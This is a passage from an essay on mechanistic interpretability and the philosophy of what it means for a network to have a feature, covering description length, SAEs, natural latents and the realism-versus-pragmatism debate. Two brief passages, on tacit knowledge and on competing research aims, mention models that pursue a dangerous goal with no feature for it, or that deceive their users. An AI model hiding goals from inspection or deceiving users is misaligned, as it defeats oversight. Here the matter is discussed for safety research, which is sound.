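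This isn't yet evidence that the circuits read two sets of directions for the same content. The descriptions cover when a subcomponent matters, not whether the direction for "it" is a combination of more general directions. The matrices that read the activation in that attention layer use 289 subcomponents in total, and the activation has 768 entries, so all 289 read directions could be independent. Bushnaq's example, by contrast, fits 1,050 directions into fifty dimensions. The researchers compared what different attention heads read when they copy information from recent words. Most pairs of heads overlapped about as much as random matrices would, or slightly less, which the researchers call weak evidence for distinct subspaces. Even strong evidence would show only that the heads read different information, while the animals example needs circuits that read the same information in two ways.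 Comparing the 289 read directions would be a natural way to look for such circuits.

Bushnaq and colleagues also say that their objective minimises the length of a description of the weights in use, when they actually want a short description of the computation, including how subcomponents interact at a neuron. They know of no general measure of how simple a computation is.

### The language of the code

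Every bit count so far depends on the choice of code. For the coin, suppose the sender and receiver have agreed on one-bit names for "fair" and "60% heads". The fair coin then takes 101 bits and the biased coin takes 98.1, so the biased coin now gives the shorter code. If both sides already know the thousand animal directions, the animals also give the shorter code from the first activation.

A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, limits this freedom. Complexities measured in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant doesn't depend on the data, so an account whose advantage keeps growing is eventually shorter in both languages. But the constant may be thousands of bits, so the theorem doesn't help us choose between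 two descriptions of a single network whose lengths differ by a few hundred.

Parameter decomposition faces this problem too. Braun and colleagues measured simplicity partly by how many independent directions a component uses in each weight matrix, so a computation spread over two layers can count as more complex than the same computation in one layer. They would prefer a measure that doesn't depend on how the architecture divides the computation.

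### Goals and errors

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that simplicity can fail even with unlimited data. They wanted to infer what an agent wants from what it does, when the agent also makes mistakes. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. An explanation consists of a reward function $R$, which represents the agent's goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour, with

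$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Someone who lights a cigarette may be acting rationally on a desire to smoke or irrationally despite a desire to quit. We can't tell which from the policy alone. Choosing the simplest pair of goals and planner doesn't settle the question, because three absurd pairs are always among the simplest. In one, the agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does. In another, it has no goals, and the planner just produces the policy. In the third, it is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of everything it does.

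The proof starts from the fact that any correct pair lets us compute the policy, so no correct pair can be much shorter than the policy. Each absurd pair can be written as the policy plus a fixed instruction, such as "reward whatever this policy does". The absurd pairs are therefore within a constant number of bits of the shortest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of human goals and biases would be longer, because it contains information that isn't in the policy.

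In the exclusive-or network, swapping a label for its negation had no consequences. Reversing the agent's goals and planner together also leaves its behaviour unchanged, but it reverses what would count as helping the agent. The same problem arises when someone describes a network as running an intended algorithm with occasional errors. "It adds, but sometimes makes mistakes" and "it computes exactly what it outputs" both fit every answer the network gives. Looking inside the network may help, for example by revealing an addition circuit and a separate source of interference. But someone still has to decide, on grounds other than length, that the interference counts as an error.

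### Simple functions and simple mechanisms

There is one good reason to expect simplicity in neural networks specifically, which is that training seems to favour it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that give a yes-or-no answer to seven yes-or-no inputs. Choosing the weights at random makes the network compute some function $f$. The probability of getting each function roughly obeys

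$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $K(f)$ measures how hard it is to compress the list of the function's 128 outputs. Simple functions are therefore exponentially more likely to appear.

Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training inputs, and choosing one of them at random does no better than guessing on the remaining inputs. The networks did much better when the target function was simple. To check that the bias towards simplicity was responsible, they weakened it by using larger random starting weights. These networks still fitted the training inputs perfectly but did clearly worse on new inputs when the target was simpler. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly.

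In the Bayesian formula, the evidence for a kind of network is the probability that random weights fit the training data, which is the sum of $P(f)$ over all functions that fit. A network with a strong bias towards simple functions has higher evidence on simple data because it puts less of its probability on complicated functions.

But $K(f)$ depends only on the list of outputs. The counting pair and the difference pair in the exclusive-or network produce the same list, so they have the same $K$, and so does the network that contains both. A bias towards simple functions makes a network more likely to learn exclusive or, but it doesn't favour either circuit. A network can also compute a simple function in a complicated way. A programmer can write modular addition in one line, but the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles and hundreds of neurons.

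Training itself might still favour simple mechanisms. A mechanism that needs fewer neurons leaves the other weights free to vary, so more settings of the weights should implement it. This is consistent with the finding that networks that combined rearrangements of five objects tended to learn the representation that needs fewer neurons. If the pattern holds for other tasks, researchers could measure how strongly a given architecture favours smaller mechanisms and use that as their prior instead of a general preference for simplicity.

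## What it takes to say that a network has a feature

Preferring small mechanisms doesn't help until people agree on what counts as having a feature. Two people could agree on every weight in Bushnaq's model of a thousand animals and still disagree about whether it has an elephant feature, because they mean different things by "feature". Interpretability researchers have borrowed several standards from an older philosophical debate about when a brain represents something. These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

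### Use by the network's own circuits

Bushnaq counts something as a feature if the model's circuits read or write it. By this standard, "elephant" is a feature only if the model's circuits for facts about elephants share a read direction.

This is stricter than requiring that a direction can steer the model. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a study by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner that found 800 orthogonal vectors, each of which makes a model write code. The survey suggests that the methods may be weak or their assumptions wrong, or that a model may represent one concept in several ways. But a single feature could also produce this result. Suppose one circuit makes the model write code, and the direction it reads is an equal mix of all 800 vectors. Each vector then has a cosine similarity of 1/√800, or about 0.035,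 with that direction, so adding any one of them at about 28 times the strength affects the circuit as much as adding the direction itself. Steering would therefore find 800 vectors that activate the circuit, even though its weights would show that it reads only one direction.

However, circuits can read a direction strongly or weakly. A circuit that reads size also responds weakly to the elephant direction, so researchers have to decide how strong a response must be to count as reading it. Even if many circuits read the same direction, it could stand for elephants, large grey things or the word "elephant".

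### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds two conditions that help with this. The activations must carry information about the property, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent it. Harding treats her three conditions, information, use and misrepresentation, as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

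A probe can establish the first condition. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about a subject's number. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A worse probe would not show that the information is missing, since another probe might do better.

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher needs an intervention that makes all plausible probes for that property less certain but leaves probes for other properties almost unchanged. The probes stand in for the network's later layers, because nobody knows how those layers decode the information. The network's output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If it uses grammatical number, removing that information should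 bring both closer to 50%. A switch to "was" would change the output but would not be evidence that the model uses number.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a language model that classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, keep everything else as constant as possible, and check whether the model becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

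The possibility of error also helps determine what a feature is about. In the imagined translation model, one neuron could stand for either "man" or "doctor". If it is active on a female doctor, it is wrong on the first reading and right on the second. If it stands for "man", lowering its activity should correct the gender in the translation without changing the profession. If it stands for "doctor", lowering its activity should also reduce the model's confidence in the profession.

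*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has similar requirements for information and use but omits the third condition, misrepresentation, as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits it, and objects that Harding's account depends on the choice of a task, which a general account of representation should not do. The third condition seems to affect few claims about networks. It might rule out the claim that a token's embedding represents the token, because the network looks the embedding up in a table and can hardly get it wrong.

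The first two conditions matter more in practice. For example, the activations of Llama 3.1 8B contained information about the carry, but there was little evidence that the model used it, because removing the supposed carry variable barely affected accuracy.

No experiment can meet Harding's conditions perfectly, because nobody can train every plausible probe or hold every other property constant. She therefore treats the evidence as a matter of degree, and suggests comparing an intervention with random changes of the same size. The test also depends heavily on which properties the researcher thinks to hold constant. The linear map that made a subject's gender seem to control the verb worked by also moving the activation along the direction for grammatical number. A researcher who had included a probe for number would have discovered this.

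### Patterns that compress and predict

Daniel Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, even if nothing uses the pattern and no one has found it. He imagines a picture of 900 dots in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, apart from some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the errors takes about 730 bits, so describing the picture as bars with errors still saves space. If half are wrong, the errors alone take 900 bits, so that description is no shorter than the full listing and the pattern no longer counts as real.

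Dennett also uses description length, but to decide what exists rather than which account is best, so several patterns in the same data can be real. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown has found a complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise. Both make money. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones can calculate faster and place more bets, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one of them has found a real pattern.

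In Bushnaq's example, both the thousand animals and the fifty attributes would count as real patterns, since either gives a shorter description of the activations than listing every entry. But SAE latents can also compress the activations of a transformer with random weights, so they would count as real patterns too, even though the network didn't learn them and may not use them.

The verdict also depends on which data someone wants to compress. The counting and difference accounts of the hand-built exclusive-or network describe the same pattern in its outputs, and they differ only if the data also include the neurons and the effects of changing them.

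Millhouse (2021) proposes a more strongly realist standard, under which a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. This would rule out maps that work as lookup tables, because they grow with the number of inputs, but it would not rule out the simple map used to find the carry.

### Choosing a vocabulary

If both Jones and Brown are right, there may be nothing left to discover that would settle which pattern to use. Rudolf Carnap took this view of many philosophical disputes in his 1950 essay "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology". Someone who already talks about numbers can use arithmetic to find out whether there is a prime number above a hundred. But Carnap thought that the question of whether numbers really exist, if it means anything, is about whether to adopt the vocabulary of numbers at all. That is a practical choice,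 and it depends partly on how simple and fruitful the vocabulary is.

The line-counting study of Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this division. Anyone can check whether some latent is active between 35 and 55 characters, which is a question within the vocabulary of latents. But whether the model "really" has ten features or one curve looks more like a choice of vocabulary, since the ten latents reproduce the curve almost exactly. The researchers preferred the curve partly for the practical reason that it gave a shorter description.

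W. V. Quine objected in 1951 that no sharp line separates choosing a language from accepting a theory. Examples from interpretability give this some support. Someone who describes a network's representation of the days of the week as seven unrelated directions has also predicted that steering halfway from Monday to Wednesday won't favour Tuesday. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that choosing an SAE commits the researcher to the theory that features are sparse and linear, and that choosing a TopK SAE adds the assumption that features are not usually both weakly active and important. Researchers therefore have to compare the predictions of two descriptions before they can treat any remaining difference as a choice of words.

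### When two vocabularies must translate

The choice of vocabulary matters less if anything said in one can be translated into the other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such translation is guaranteed. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must fully explain the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so that the two are independent once its value is known. Alice wants to be sure she can work out her variable from Bob's, whichever one he uses.

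She can be sure of this if and only if her variable Λ meets two conditions:

$$X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda\quad\text{(mediation)},\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)\quad\text{(redundancy)}.$$

Both observers already meet the mediation condition. Redundancy means that either observation is enough to determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an approximate example, because it can be determined from any fair-sized chunk of the gas, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

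To prove this, first suppose that Alice's variable is redundant. It is then part of what the observations have in common. Bob's variable must capture everything they have in common, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could choose $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, since the two are independent given either one. If Alice can translate from both choices, she can determine her variable from each observation alone, so it is redundant.

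Two models can agree about every observation even if their hidden variables can't be translated into each other. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two fair coins that match 90% of the time. Alice uses $X_1$ as her hidden variable and Bob uses $X_2$. They make identical predictions, but knowing Bob's variable leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. There is no exact natural latent here, because neither coin determines anything about the other with certainty.

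The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. One batch predicts the majority in the other to within 0.058 bits on average, so by the theorem, the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

We can apply this to the animals with two passages that each contain enough to identify the same animal and have nothing else in common. The animal's identity is then a natural latent, and so is the full list of its attributes, provided that no two animals share the same list. The theorem guarantees that the animal and attribute vocabularies translate into each other, which neither side in that dispute denied. The theorem is about observations of the world, so it doesn't settle their disagreement about what circuits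 read.

*SharedSAE* (2026) looks for a common vocabulary in real networks by training one dictionary for several language models. When a description of a latent held up in one model, it largely held up in the others, and scores for the latents' effects on the output were correlated between models. The study concludes that some functional structure carries over, but not that a shared latent has the same causal role in each model. The models may also agree partly because much of their training text comes from similar sources.

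### Knowledge that no feature carries

Every standard so far has assumed that a network's knowledge corresponds to some identifiable variable. Lewis Smith argues against the strong feature hypothesis partly because he thinks it need not. A player might choose a legal chess move by consulting a mental picture of the board, but would then have to decide which moves are legal in the picture, which is much the same problem. At some point the system has to act correctly without consulting anything further. Smith, following an earlier essay by Dennett, calls this kind of knowledge tacit. A network might move knights correctly because of many circuits and rules of thumb, with no single feature for how knights move.

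His other chess example is AlphaZero, which combines a network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep found better positions on average. The preference must appear somewhere in the system, but the reasons for it may not be recorded anywhere. This example concerns the whole program more than the network, since ordinary code runs the search. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

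A system can pursue a goal without representing it. Smith points out that many animals are good at spreading their genes although nothing inside them represents that goal. This matters for safety because, if the same were true of a model, researchers could check every feature for a dangerous goal and miss it.

Failing to find a feature is weak evidence for tacit knowledge, because the method may assume the wrong format, as when a linear probe is applied to two features that share one number. Editing or retraining the network would give better evidence. If a network stores one rule for knight moves and applies it to all 64 squares of a chessboard, a single edit should be able to change how knights move from every square, and training the network on a new rule for ten squares should also affect the other 54. If it has a separate circuit for each square, each edit should affect only one square,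 and the new rule should not spread.

A network could also fall between these cases, with one circuit for the edges and another for the centre. A researcher can always compute a variable from all 64 circuits and call it the rule, but if that were enough, every system would store every rule it follows, much as Putnam's rock runs every program.

### Judging whole explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi focus on explanations more than single features. They argue that the learned structure of a network that generalises contains an explanation of the network's behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. An interpretation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so matching outputs is not enough. In the exclusive-or network, the counting pair gives all the right answers but leaves out half the neurons that contribute to the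 score, so it only partly matches the network.

They also call an explanation mechanistic only if it concerns the model itself rather than the software around it, refers to real parts of the model, follows the chain of causes from input to output, and is falsifiable. These requirements exclude many accounts but don't rank the ones that remain.

To rank explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of virtues in *Evaluating Explanations*, drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The first is the Bayesian approach. The second is Thomas Kuhn's, which lists accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The third is David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, so that changing any detail would spoil it. The fourth holds that explanations should appeal to general laws.

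The corner account of networks that combine rearrangements scores well on this list because it explains more than either earlier account and supports better proofs. Other cases are harder because virtues can conflict, and a list of virtues doesn't include a rule for weighing, say, accuracy against simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on what the interpreter already understands and wants to do. Someone who needs a safety guarantee may require a much more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

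A faithful explanation might still be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model can use it but nobody can effectively translate it into terms that people understand. The strong version of their principle of explanatory optimism holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems within some class of complexity, and the weak version holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak version is true, but they don't argue that either version is.

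The principle is hard to test because it allows people as much time as they need, along with memory aids and better explanations. A concept that nobody understands today therefore doesn't refute it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask others to make it precise. One way would be to give people a fixed amount of time and a fixed set of tools, then test whether they can predict the effects of interventions they haven't seen. Repeated failure would count against the principle for that kind of model, though it wouldn't rule out every possible explanation of the model.

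### From a finding to a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* focuses more on the steps researchers skip when they claim to have found a feature than on how to define a feature. Hu and colleagues number their principles from 0 to 5, and each corresponds to a question that a finding may leave open. The cases in the table come from the studies described earlier.

| Principle | Question | Case |
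|---|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | How much of the result depends on the method? | Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can share as little as 30% of their features |
| 1. Object | Is this the right kind of thing to look for? | The days of the week could be seven directions or one circle |
| 2. Use | Does the network use the information? | A readout of organisms' categories was accurate, but few interventions based on it worked |
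| 3. Role | What does the part do? | Addition networks need their circles, whether they work like a clock or a pizza |
| 4. Organisation | How do the parts depend on each other? | An exclusive-or network still works after losing either of its two circuits |
| 5. Invariance | What stays the same in other networks? | Clock and pizza networks both combine approximate cosets |

Many examples of these problems come from neuroscience, where researchers ran into them earlier. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption therefore overstates the region's contribution to the song, because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that depend on that region.

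An experiment on mice shows how to investigate organisation. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either half can therefore maintain the plan and help to restore the other. The exclusive-or network has a simpler kind of redundancy, since each pair of neurons can work without the other but neither restores the other.

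The last principle leads back to principle 1, because what is stable may not be what the researcher first looked for. Hu and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual SAE features varied between training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. If this holds generally, a claim that a network has a certain subspace is safer than a claim about any one direction in it.

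The principles help identify what is missing from an argument. For example, showing that a latent is active on French text doesn't establish whether the network uses it. But the principles don't specify how much evidence is enough at any step, and two researchers could follow all of them and still disagree about whether to call the result a feature.

### The case for realism

A realist holds that a network has certain features whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe them. The strongest evidence for this view comes from small networks. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies in a network that does addition. Deleting those five destroyed the network's accuracy, but deleting all the others did not reduce it. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the five frequencies were only a convenient description.

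The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a more general argument for realism about representation. Some systems have internal parts that correlate with or correspond to things in the world and interact in ways that help the system perform a task. Shea argues that we can explain why such a system succeeds by referring to what its parts represent. In an addition network, the explanation is that points on a circle correspond to numbers and the network combines those points in a way that matches addition.

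Leo Gao, who has worked on SAEs at OpenAI, defends a research programme that fits this view. The programme, known as ambitious interpretability, aims to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao regards it as a long-term bet worth making because a deep understanding of the mechanism should still apply when models change, while a shallow one may not.

### The case for pragmatism

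Pragmatists judge a description by what people can do with it. Statisticians have had a similar argument about factor analysis, which uses a few hidden variables, such as "verbal ability", to explain correlations between test scores. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that researchers name these variables and then treat them as real. He thought "verbal ability" was only shorthand for the observed correlations, though it could still be extremely helpful.

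Pragmatists can also cite the results of attempts to find a unique description. Different SAEs give different features for the same network, several circuits can produce the same behaviour, and there are many ways to divide a curve into latents. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we shouldn't expect a single answer about what carries representations in a network or what format they take, because a network may contain several kinds of representation. A pragmatist can accept this without changing their position, and use whichever description works for the part of the network being studied.

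Neel Nanda now argues for pragmatic interpretability. He wants researchers to work on real models and judge their progress by empirical feedback, even if their understanding remains partial. This position is compatible with believing that features exist. Someone can even believe that a network has one true set of variables and still think looking for all of them is a poor use of the next few years.

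### Different predictions and different aims

Nanda and Gao disagree partly about what interpretability is for, and no experiment can settle that. But Gao's reason for aiming higher includes a testable prediction. Researchers could give two teams the same time to predict when a model will deceive its users, with one team looking for the full circuit and the other using whatever works best, such as a probe. They would then train the model further and check whose predictions still hold, without letting either team adjust its method. If the probe did as well as the circuit on many models, Gao's prediction would look weaker. If the probe failed and the circuit did not, short-term feedback would have favoured the wrong method.

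Realists can also make predictions about features if they say what kind of thing a feature is. A realist who thinks features are a list of single directions should expect methods to agree more about the list as they improve. The disagreement between SAEs counts against current latents being that list, but not against the view that features are subspaces or curves. A realist who switches to a new kind of feature after every failed prediction no longer predicts anything. A pragmatist has a similar problem if "useful" can mean useful for any purpose, since almost any description is useful for something.

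In other cases, people differ only in their aims. In Chan's example of coloured eggs and cubes, someone who wants to reconstruct the network's program should use the two variables, while someone looking for errors may prefer the four groups. They agree about the weights, the activations and the result of every intervention, and neither has reason to persuade the other to switch.
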